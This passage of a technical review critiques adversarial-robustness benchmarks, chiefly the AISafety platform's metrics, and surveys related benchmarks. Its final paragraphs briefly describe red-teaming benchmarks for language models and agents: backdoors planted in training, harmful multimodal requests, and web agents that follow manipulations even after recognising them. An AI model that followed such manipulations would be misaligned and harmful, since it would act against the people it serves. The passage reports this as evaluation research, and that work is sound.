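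The l1 and l2 images in that table can't have respected the stated budgets, so comparing them with l-infinity images that did can't show which norm makes less visible attacks or which attacks a defence resists best. The 2022 version may have the opposite imbalance, since its l1 attack left images 99.9% similar to the originals and may simply have had a small budget. If so, PAT's 71.7% doesn't show that it is especially resistant to l1 attacks.

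This counts partly in the framework's favour. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the l1 attacks were highly effective, but the visibility metrics showed that the attacked images no longer resembled photographs. Liu and colleagues introduced these metrics to catch this kind of fault, but they then misinterpreted the results as a fact about norms.

The coverage results in the 2021 version have the same mismatch. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, l-infinity PGD images reached 95.3% on KMNCov, l2 images 71.8% and l1 images 50.9%. Liu and colleagues concluded that l-infinity attacks exercise more of the network. But the network may respond similarly to images distorted beyond recognition, which would lower their coverage whatever the norm. They also wrote that black-box attacks cover more neurons. On the same model, the black-box attack NATTACK scored slightly higher than l-infinity PGD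 on KMNCov, at 96.2%, but lower on NBCov, at 41.5% against 44.6%.

### When boundary distance and accuracy disagree

The results most relevant to the paper's central claim are those where another metric conflicts with accuracy. The clearest case is ImageNet in the 2022 version. The undefended model has an EBD (distance to the decision boundary, where higher is better) of 35.2, while PAT, which is trained to resist attacks, has 18.1. By this metric, the undefended model is almost twice as robust as PAT.

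The explanation lies in EBD's use of random directions. Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and that the shortest path to it has length $r$ and runs in direction $w$. Along any other direction $v$, with both directions written as vectors of length one, the image has to travel

$$\frac{r}{v \cdot w}$$

before its predicted class changes. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to $w$, and $v \cdot w$ is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. An ImageNet picture of the usual size, 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, has 150,528 dimensions. The best of 1,000 random directions would still overestimate the shortest distance by a factor of about 120. For CIFAR-10 the factor would be about 17. A white-box attack has no such difficulty because the gradient points it towards $w$.

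If the boundaries were flat, overestimation would increase every model's distance by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change only if the boundaries have different shapes. For example, one model's boundary might be 0.1 away in a few directions and 35 away in most others, while a second model's is 2 away at its closest and 18 away elsewhere. The first model would look more robust when tested in random directions, but an attacker could fool it with a much smaller perturbation. The undefended network may resemble the first model and PAT the second.

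Errors on unmodified images could also contribute. The paper's formula measures how far an image moves until the model's answer differs from the correct label, so an image that the model gets wrong from the start would count as zero unless the authors excluded it. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images, so PAT would have more of these zeros.

In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues say that EBD concerns random noise. If so, the results don't contradict each other, because the undefended model may tolerate random noise better and still fail badly under attack. That would support their argument that one number can't describe robustness to everything. But a high EBD is no reason to expect a model to withstand an adversary.

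The 2021 version is less careful about this. It criticises TRADES for having a slightly lower EBD than PAT on CIFAR-10 (36.2 against 37.6), even though TRADES was more accurate under attack. On EBD-2, which uses an attack to look for the boundary, TRADES scored 121.8 steps and PAT 74.9. The two boundary metrics therefore rank the methods in opposite orders, and the EBD-2 ranking matches the ranking by accuracy under attack. The tables have no error bars, so we can't tell whether the 1.4 gap in EBD is meaningful.

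### One score or many?

When metrics disagree, averaging them can lead someone to choose the wrong model. Across the five white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 version, PAT's average accuracy is 49.1% and TRADES's is 47.8%, though the paper does not compute these averages. But an attacker who knows the model will pick the attack that works best, so the lowest accuracy is the better comparison. It is 34.5% for PAT and 35.5% for TRADES, which puts TRADES ahead.

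The example shows that the scoring method can reverse a ranking, but a difference of one point is too small to settle which defence is better. On 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each figure. Even the lowest figure may overstate the robustness of both models. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and a second succeeds on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each, but an attacker who uses both can fool the model on every image. AutoAttack avoids this problem among its own four attacks.

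DEEPSEC did average its results across attacks, and Carlini explained what a robustness of 60% meant on that platform. The attacker first picks a norm at random, with a 50% chance of l-infinity, 45% of l2 and 5% of a count of changed pixels. The attacker then picks a random attack designed for that norm, and fails 60% of the time. No real attacker would behave like this. Because it used averages, DEEPSEC also rated a weak form of adversarial training above other defences on CIFAR-10, although this training had been less robust than PGD training under every norm in earlier attacks.

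Carlini had other complaints that bear on AISafety:

- DEEPSEC trained its PGD defence for 20 passes through the data instead of 83, on a network that was too small, and so underrated it. The weak TRADES result in the 2022 AISafety paper raises a similar suspicion.
- DEEPSEC gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, enough to make many of its comparisons meaningless. The 2021 AISafety tables give no error bars either.
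- DEEPSEC tested defences against attacks that they never claimed to resist. Carlini asked evaluators to say so explicitly when they do this.

The last complaint limits what we can conclude from the l1 and l2 results. PAT's designers claimed resistance only to small l-infinity changes, so a failure against an l1 attack would be useful to know about before deploying PAT but wouldn't contradict their claim. AISafety avoids DEEPSEC's most serious mistake by running white-box attacks directly on each defended model and labeling transfer results as such.

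RobustBench is the main example of the alternative, a single worst-case score. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on every model. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks designed for a particular model, because new defences could become overfitted to AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

These corrections can change a model's score and rank. One model based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but a transfer attack from the model it was built on cut this to 64.20%. MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity attacks with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but a better attack reduced it to 73.10% and second place. The top model in April 2026 was a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its accuracy was 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. PGD training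 from 2018 has an accuracy of 44.04% under attack. The newest entries date from 2024, so progress on this table has slowed or researchers have lost interest in it.

A worst-case score measures how often a known attack can beat a model at one budget, which is the right thing to measure for security. But *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong et al., 2020) found that the relative robustness of models can change with the attack's configuration, so it plots curves instead of reporting a single number.

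Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators use attacks in all three norms, at least one gradient-free attack, tests on corrupted images, and measurements of confidence and internal structure. Corruptions such as snow and blur are common outside the laboratory, and a defence that helps against attackers may not help against these. In the 2021 experiments, SAT and PAT still gave wrong answers with high confidence when an attack succeeded, so a user couldn't have relied on low confidence as a warning. Liu and colleagues also hope that structural metrics, unlike a leaderboard position, will help designers build better defences, for instance by training a model to keep its neuron sensitivity low.

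These arguments justify reporting several metrics, but not letting a good result on one offset a bad result on another. For example, a model that an attacker can fool on every image isn't secure, even if it classifies snowy images accurately.

In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to get the benefits of both approaches by merging 26 metrics into one score. They tested 15 ImageNet models with 12 white-box and 12 black-box attacks, then combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so a correct answer to a hard question counts for more. *CANARY* treats the models as students and the measurements as questions.

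The theory assumes that all the questions measure a single underlying ability. This is often reasonable for exam questions on one subject, but whether it holds for robustness is close to the question in dispute, and CANARY's results only partly support it. Sun and colleagues calculated separate scores from white-box and black-box attacks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The two rankings mostly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, but some models rank very differently in the two. ViT, an image classifier based on the transformer design, had the third-best score against white-box attacks, 0.76, but scored only 0.36 against black-box attacks, where ten models did better. ConvNeXt scored 0.31 against white-box attacks and 0.76 against black-box attacks.

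Merging several measures into one score can also hide how often attacks succeed, which is what matters most to a defender. White-box attacks fooled DenseNet on 96.1% of images and ConvNeXt on 91.6%, yet DenseNet's white-box score was 0.67, more than twice ConvNeXt's. The score also depends on how confident the wrong answers were and how large a change the attacks needed, and these evidently outweighed the success rate.

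Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues have since applied item response theory to language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted it to eight safety benchmarks, partly because they found aggregated scores hard to trust when the benchmarks overlap, and their analysis uses three underlying abilities instead of one. The same approach could test whether AISafety's metrics measure one kind of robustness or several, but it would need results from far more models than the handful in either version of the AISafety paper.

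## What became of the platform, and how does it relate to Aishan Liu's other benchmarks?

The 2021 version of the paper describes AISafety as a set of five modules built on PyTorch, a common library for neural networks:

- The database module stores datasets and trained models.
- The defence module offers 10 ways to make a model more robust.
- The attack module contains 15 adversarial attacks and 19 corruptions.
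- The prediction module runs the model and puts its inputs and outputs into a standard format.
- The evaluation module computes the 23 metrics.

The modules are independent, so a user can switch to another attack, defence, metric or model by changing a parameter. To add a new attack, a programmer writes a class that inherits from the platform's base class, a template that the other modules are already written to call.

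Liu and colleagues also say that the platform accepts models written in any language, such as Java or C. The user packs the model into a Docker container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and the platform exchanges data with the container in a fixed format. This setup probably limits what the platform can measure. The paper's table classes 13 of its 24 rows of metrics as white-box, and many of these need gradients or neuron outputs, which a container that returns only answers would not supply.

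The paper compares AISafety with six other tools, including DEEPSEC and the attack libraries CleverHans and Foolbox. According to the paper, only AISafety analyzes a model's internals or supports competitions. The paper also lists self-driving, automatic checkout and interactive robots as scenarios the platform covers, though the experiments in both versions use only image classification.

### One evaluation from model to report

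Suppose a user wants to know whether PAT (adversarial training with PGD) makes a ResNet-18 network more robust on CIFAR-10. The user takes the test images from the database module and trains a second copy of the network with PAT from the defence module. The attack module then alters the images, the prediction module runs both networks on them, and the evaluation module computes the chosen metrics. The 2022 version of the paper gives these results for the two networks:

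| Metric | Undefended | PAT |
|---|---|---|
| CA (clean accuracy) | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| AAW, l-infinity PGD | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| AAB, NATTACK | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| AAB, Boundary Attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EBD (distance to boundary) | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| EBD-2 (steps to boundary) | 8.6 | 46.9 |
| KMNCov, l-infinity PGD images | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| ASS, l-infinity PGD images | 95.2% | 96.1% |

PAT lowers clean accuracy by 10.7 points but raises accuracy under two quite different attacks by about 35 points. The last two rows show that the attacked test images still looked much like the originals and that, in both networks, they activated neurons across most of their normal ranges.

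The EBD-2 figures are easier to interpret as distances. Each step of the attack moves a pixel by at most 0.0005, so 46.9 steps move it by at most 0.023. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 6 of the 255 brightness levels. The undefended network fails after a change of about 1 level. These are averages, but they fit the accuracy figures well.

All five CIFAR-10 models in the paper score 0.0% against Boundary Attack, including AWP, which does best against the other attacks. These scores probably mean very little. The attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, then moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. It therefore always ends with a misclassified image, so accuracy will be zero for any model unless the evaluator discards results that exceed the perturbation budget. AISafety makes such scores easy to produce, but users still have to know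 how the attack works to interpret them.

### From AISafety to Chongming

From the start, AISafety was meant to provide evaluation standards, tools for locating a model's faults, and demonstrations in image classification, text sentiment analysis and speech recognition, according to its introduction page (*项目简介*). The page describes the project as part of a larger effort to build an open-source AI community.

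The Beihang lab now calls the platform Chongming (重明) and describes something considerably larger than the 2021 release:

| | AISafety, 2021 version of the paper | Chongming, according to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 15 | over 20 |
| Corruptions | 19 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 23 metrics | over 30 algorithms in five groups |
| Models | several, number not given | over 60 for vision, over 30 for language |

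The lab also says that Chongming generates explanatory reports and includes simulated 3D environments. It says the platform is part of an AI testing platform at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has evaluated the algorithms and systems of 15 leading AI companies, but it doesn't name the companies or give their results. If the claims are right, AISafety has had more influence through government and industry testing than you'd expect from its academic record, though outsiders can't judge how good those evaluations were.

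There is little independent evidence that the platform has been used. The best example is AI-Testing, a code repository on OpenI, a Chinese hosting site, with a project page at Tsinghua University. Its instructions for testing image models refer to sample files from the Chongming project, and so do the instructions for its speech module, which attacks a speech-recognition model called Deep Speech. The instructions don't explain how the two projects are related, so the repository may be a joint effort rather than an example of independent use.

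AI-Testing's image example is a small version of the evaluation above. One command attacks a ResNet-20 network with FGSM, computes ALDp (the size of the change relative to the image) and saves the result to a folder. This is a poor test of the network's robustness, although the instructions present it as one, because FGSM's changes are almost the same size whatever the model. In the 2022 AISafety experiments on CIFAR-10, ALDp under FGSM was 6.5% or 6.6% for all five models, while their accuracy under attack differed widely.

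A team called WindPassStreet posted its solution to the first track of an "AISafety CVPR2022 Challenge" on the same hosting site. The challenge's name suggests a link with the platform but doesn't prove that the organisers ran the contest on it.

MindSpore (2023), Huawei's deep-learning project, published code for neuron sensitivity, one of AISafety's 23 metrics, in its security toolkit MindArmour. The code doesn't mention AISafety, and the metric is older than the platform, so this is evidence of the metric's spread rather than the platform's.

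Huawei's calculation of neuron sensitivity also differs from the one in the AISafety paper. Suppose an attack changes a neuron's two outputs from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The paper's formula averages the sizes of the two changes, which gives 2. Huawei's code averages the outputs first, so it compares 2 with 2 and finds no change. It also sums the results over the test images rather than averaging them, so testing twice as many images roughly doubles the score. The two methods can therefore give largely unrelated figures for the same network.

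The lab says that the core is open source and that it won an award from the OpenI community. The documentation of AISafety (2020) still carries its original copyright date, which suggests that the public guide has not been updated to match the platform the lab now describes.

### The other image benchmarks

Aishan Liu worked on several more robustness benchmarks after the first AISafety manuscript. They mostly hold the measurement fixed and vary the network's design, the software it runs on, its numerical precision or the scene in front of the camera.

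*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) varies the network's design and training. It covers 49 standard architectures, over 1,200 networks from an automated search, and more than ten training techniques, all on ImageNet. It tests the models against adversarial attacks, natural corruptions and "system noise", meaning small differences in how software decodes or resizes an image. Among models of comparable size and training, convolutional networks (the traditional design for images) did better than transformers against corruptions and system noise, but worse against adversarial attacks.

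The 2022 version of the AISafety paper criticises RobustART for using accuracy as its only metric, although Aishan Liu is an author of both. The description is fair, but RobustART's result weakens the criticism, because accuracy alone was enough to show that no single ranking of architectures holds for every kind of noise. Accuracy measured under many conditions can evidently reveal some of what Liu and colleagues wanted additional metrics to show, though not what happens inside the network.

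*SysNoise* (2023) examines the third kind of noise in more detail. Aishan Liu's *Selected Publications* lists Yan Wang, Yuhang Li, Ruihao Gong and Liu as equal first authors. A company may train a model with one image decoder and deploy it on a device that uses another, or the device may do its arithmetic at lower precision. Each mismatch is tiny, but they add up. The benchmark sorts them by whether they arise before, during or after the model's own computation, and measures their effect on more than 20 models in image classification, object detection, segmentation and language processing. Data augmentation and adversarial training, the usual remedies for other noise, gave limited protection. None of AISafety's 19 corruptions or 15 attacks comes from such mismatches, so SysNoise covers a kind of failure that the framework left out.

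*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Aishan Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits so that they can run on phones and other small devices. On ImageNet, quantised models resisted adversarial attacks better than the full-precision originals but were more vulnerable to corruptions and system noise, and using fewer bits generally strengthened both effects. Rounding can hide the gradients that many attacks use, so the gain in adversarial robustness is convincing only where gradient-free attacks confirm it.

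*LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) moves from classifying photographs to detecting lane markings. It contains 14 kinds of visual illusion, caused by things such as shadows, reflections and tyre marks, in 94 simulated scenes with 90,292 images. The tested detectors lost an average of 5.37% in accuracy and 10.70% in F1 score, which penalises both missed and false lanes. Shadows caused the largest average loss in accuracy, at 7.39%. In simulation, the illusions also led two real driving systems, OpenPilot and Apollo, to make wrong decisions.

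| Benchmark | What it varies | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| AISafety | Attacks, corruptions and defences | 23 metrics of the images and the model |
| RobustART | Architecture and training | Accuracy under three kinds of noise |
| SysNoise | Software and hardware at deployment | Loss of performance on each task |
| RobustMQ | Numerical precision | Accuracy under three kinds of noise |
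| LanEvil | Appearance of the road | Loss of lane-detection accuracy and F1 |

Only AISafety's simplest metrics reappear in the four later benchmarks. RobustART and RobustMQ measure accuracy on clean, attacked and corrupted images, which corresponds to CA, AAW and the error behind mCE. LanEvil and SysNoise report performance losses similar to RmCE, which subtracts the clean error. The main results of the four benchmarks do not include neuron coverage or distance to the decision boundary.

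Some of the change follows from the subject matter. A shadow across a road isn't a small change to each pixel, so an l-infinity perturbation budget would be meaningless for LanEvil. But RobustMQ could have measured neuron sensitivity before and after quantisation, which might have helped to explain why the two kinds of robustness moved in opposite directions.

Other papers from the same group pursued some of the ideas behind the neglected metrics. In 2023, Simin Li, Aishan Liu and others studied how natural an object looks after a physical attack alters it, a quality that ASS and PSD are meant to measure in altered images. They collected people's ratings and recorded where the raters looked, which is a better basis for claims about human perception than an index computed from pixels. Also in 2023, Aishan Liu, Shiyu Tang and colleagues followed the AISafety advice to attack in several norms.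 They compared 20 adversarially trained architectures and found that convolutional networks tended to overfit to the attack used in training, while some transformers were more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

### Language models and embodied agents

dblp's *Aishan Liu* page, part of a bibliography of computer science, shows how far the work has since moved from image classifiers. By 2025 it included benchmarks for gender bias in vision-language models, backdoors in language models (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training) and the compression of language models. The habit of benchmarking clearly carried over. The idea of taking many different measurements of one model carried over much less, at least on a reading of what the main safety benchmarks score.

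SafeBench, a 2024 manuscript published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2026, tests the safety of multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Zonghao Ying, Aishan Liu and colleagues used language models to draw up 23 risk scenarios and write 2,300 harmful requests, each pairing text with an image. They tested 15 open models and 6 commercial ones with these requests and found safety problems in many of the models.

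SafeBench has several language models judge each answer and deliberate like a jury, because free-form answers can't be checked against preset labels the way image classifications can. This introduces a source of error that AISafety's accuracy figures don't have. If the judges all overlook some kind of harmful answer, deliberation won't correct the mistake, and a model that gives such answers could appear safe. SafeBench covers many types of harm, but its basic observation is still whether the model behaved harmfully.

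AgentSafe (2025), by Aishan Liu, Zonghao Ying and colleagues, tests embodied agents, in which a vision-language model controls a body such as a household robot. It gives agents hazardous instructions in a simulator and translates their plans into simple actions that the simulated body can carry out. The first version has 45 scenarios and 1,350 hazardous tasks. The tests cover the perception, planning and action stages.

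Separating these stages is closer to the original AISafety idea, because the same outcome can have different causes. One robot may refuse a dangerous instruction, while another accepts it, makes a workable plan and then fails to pick up the object. Neither does harm in the simulator, so a score based only on completed actions would rate them equally, even though the second would become dangerous once its grip improved.

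*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which also has Aishan Liu as an author, goes furthest in this direction. It tests agents that use websites on a person's behalf, with 2,970 recorded runs across six simulated sites. For each failure, it examines the agent's reasoning, actions and final outcome. An agent may recognize a manipulation and follow it anyway, or miss it and escape harm by luck, and these faults need different fixes. The argument closely resembles the 2021 case against judging a classifier by its outputs alone, but the new measurements are not based on the earlier formulas. An agent's written reasoning is also easier to inspect than a neuron's output, though it may not accurately explain why the agent acted.
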